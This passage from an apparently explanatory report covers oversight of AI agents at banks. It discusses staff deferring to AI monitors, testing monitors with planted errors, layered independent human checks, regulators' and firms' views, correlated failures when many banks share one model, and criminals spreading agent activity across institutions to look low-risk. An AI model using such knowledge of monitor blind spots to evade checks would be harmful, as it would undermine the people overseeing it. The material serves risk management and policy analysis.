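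With AI monitoring, staff defer to the monitor instead of the agent, because they assume that an action without an alert is fine. This can still be an improvement, because a bank can test a monitor overnight on 1,000 planted errors, which it could never ask of a human reviewer, and can repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model. The bank also needs people to check random actions that raised no alert, because planted errors include only mistakes that somebody thought of.

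### Several human checks

The European Banking Authority, an EU body that helps write detailed rules for banks, has called for human checks at several points in a process. For a business loan, one person could check the AI-extracted figures against the borrower's accounts. A second could review the recommendation, and a third could confirm the account number before the bank sends the money. The first check would be especially useful for an assistant that extracts figures with little more than 80% accuracy, because every later step relies on those figures.

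Extra checks help only if each reviewer works independently. If three people each look for the same kind of error and catch half of what reaches them, about 12 or 13 out of 100 errors will get through. If the second and third people assume that the first has caught the errors, closer to 50 will get through. Adding a second person did not help significantly in Skitka's experiment, and a TD executive neglected reports that she thought others were also receiving. Giving each reviewer different information and a different question, as in the loan example, makes it harder to leave the work to someone else.

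### What firms want

Firms' main worry is that voluntary practices will become fixed requirements. The Global Financial Markets Association, a trade group for large financial firms, raised this concern but broadly agreed with the draft (GFMA, 2026). It addressed its letter to the Fed's Michelle Bowman, who chairs the FSB's committee on supervisory and regulatory cooperation. The Fed had left agents out of its own model guidance in April.

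At Bank of England roundtables, which the Bank summarised in February 2026, banks and insurers doubted that a person can stay in the loop for everything an agent does. The staffing example supports their doubt, because approving every action is impractical at 10,000 actions a day. But the alternatives the firms preferred, such as testing and monitoring, also need people to test the monitors, examine samples and revise the triggers.

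### When many firms use the same model

All these controls work inside one firm, so none would reveal that many firms are making the same mistake. The FSB's November 2024 report named dependence on a few suppliers and correlated market behaviour among the main ways AI could threaten the financial system, according to Mondo Visione's *FSB Assesses The Financial Stability Implications Of Artificial Intelligence*. In October 2025 the FSB warned that many banks were adopting the same AI models and relying on specialised hardware from the same few suppliers, which could lead to herd behaviour, according to InfoCom's *Οι ρυθμιστές κρούουν τον κώδωνα του κινδύνου για την ΤΝ στις τράπεζες* (2025).

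Suppose each of 20 banks has a credit model with a 5% chance of failing badly in any year. On average, one bank's model fails each year. If the models fail independently, the chance that ten or more fail in the same year is roughly one in 90 million. If all 20 banks use the same model and it fails everywhere at once, each bank still has one failure every 20 years on average, but all 20 have it at the same time. The banks might then all cut lending or need new capital in the same month.

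A validator at one of these banks would see one bad year in 20 in both cases. Better validation inside the bank could make the failure less likely, but it could not show whether the other 19 banks would fail at the same time.

Many firms can also do harm together when no agent has made a mistake. For example, 30 fund managers' agents might read the same bad news about a company and each propose to sell $10 million of its bonds. At each firm, a reviewer with the expertise, information and authority to judge the sale would see that it was sensible and within the usual limits, and approve it. But if investors normally trade only $50 million of those bonds a day, the 30 sales would amount to six days' trading, and the price could collapse.

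Stephen T raised a similar concern about defences against crime. Criminals could spread their agents' activity across many institutions so that it looked low-risk to each of them. If that activity then triggered automatic asset freezes at several institutions at once, the freezes could delay other payments or leave some firms short of cash.

Detecting such patterns requires data from many firms. Supervisors can demand this data, and the FCA hopes its own agents will analyse it. The FSB's draft encourages firms to share information about AI incidents and near-misses, but a firm may not recognise its small part in a wider problem as an incident. In October 2025 the FSB found that authorities were still at a very early stage of monitoring AI and lacked common definitions and comparable data. Authorities could begin by listing which model and version each firm uses for its most important tasks.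 Firms that follow Skadden's advice to keep a central inventory of their AI would already have most of this information.
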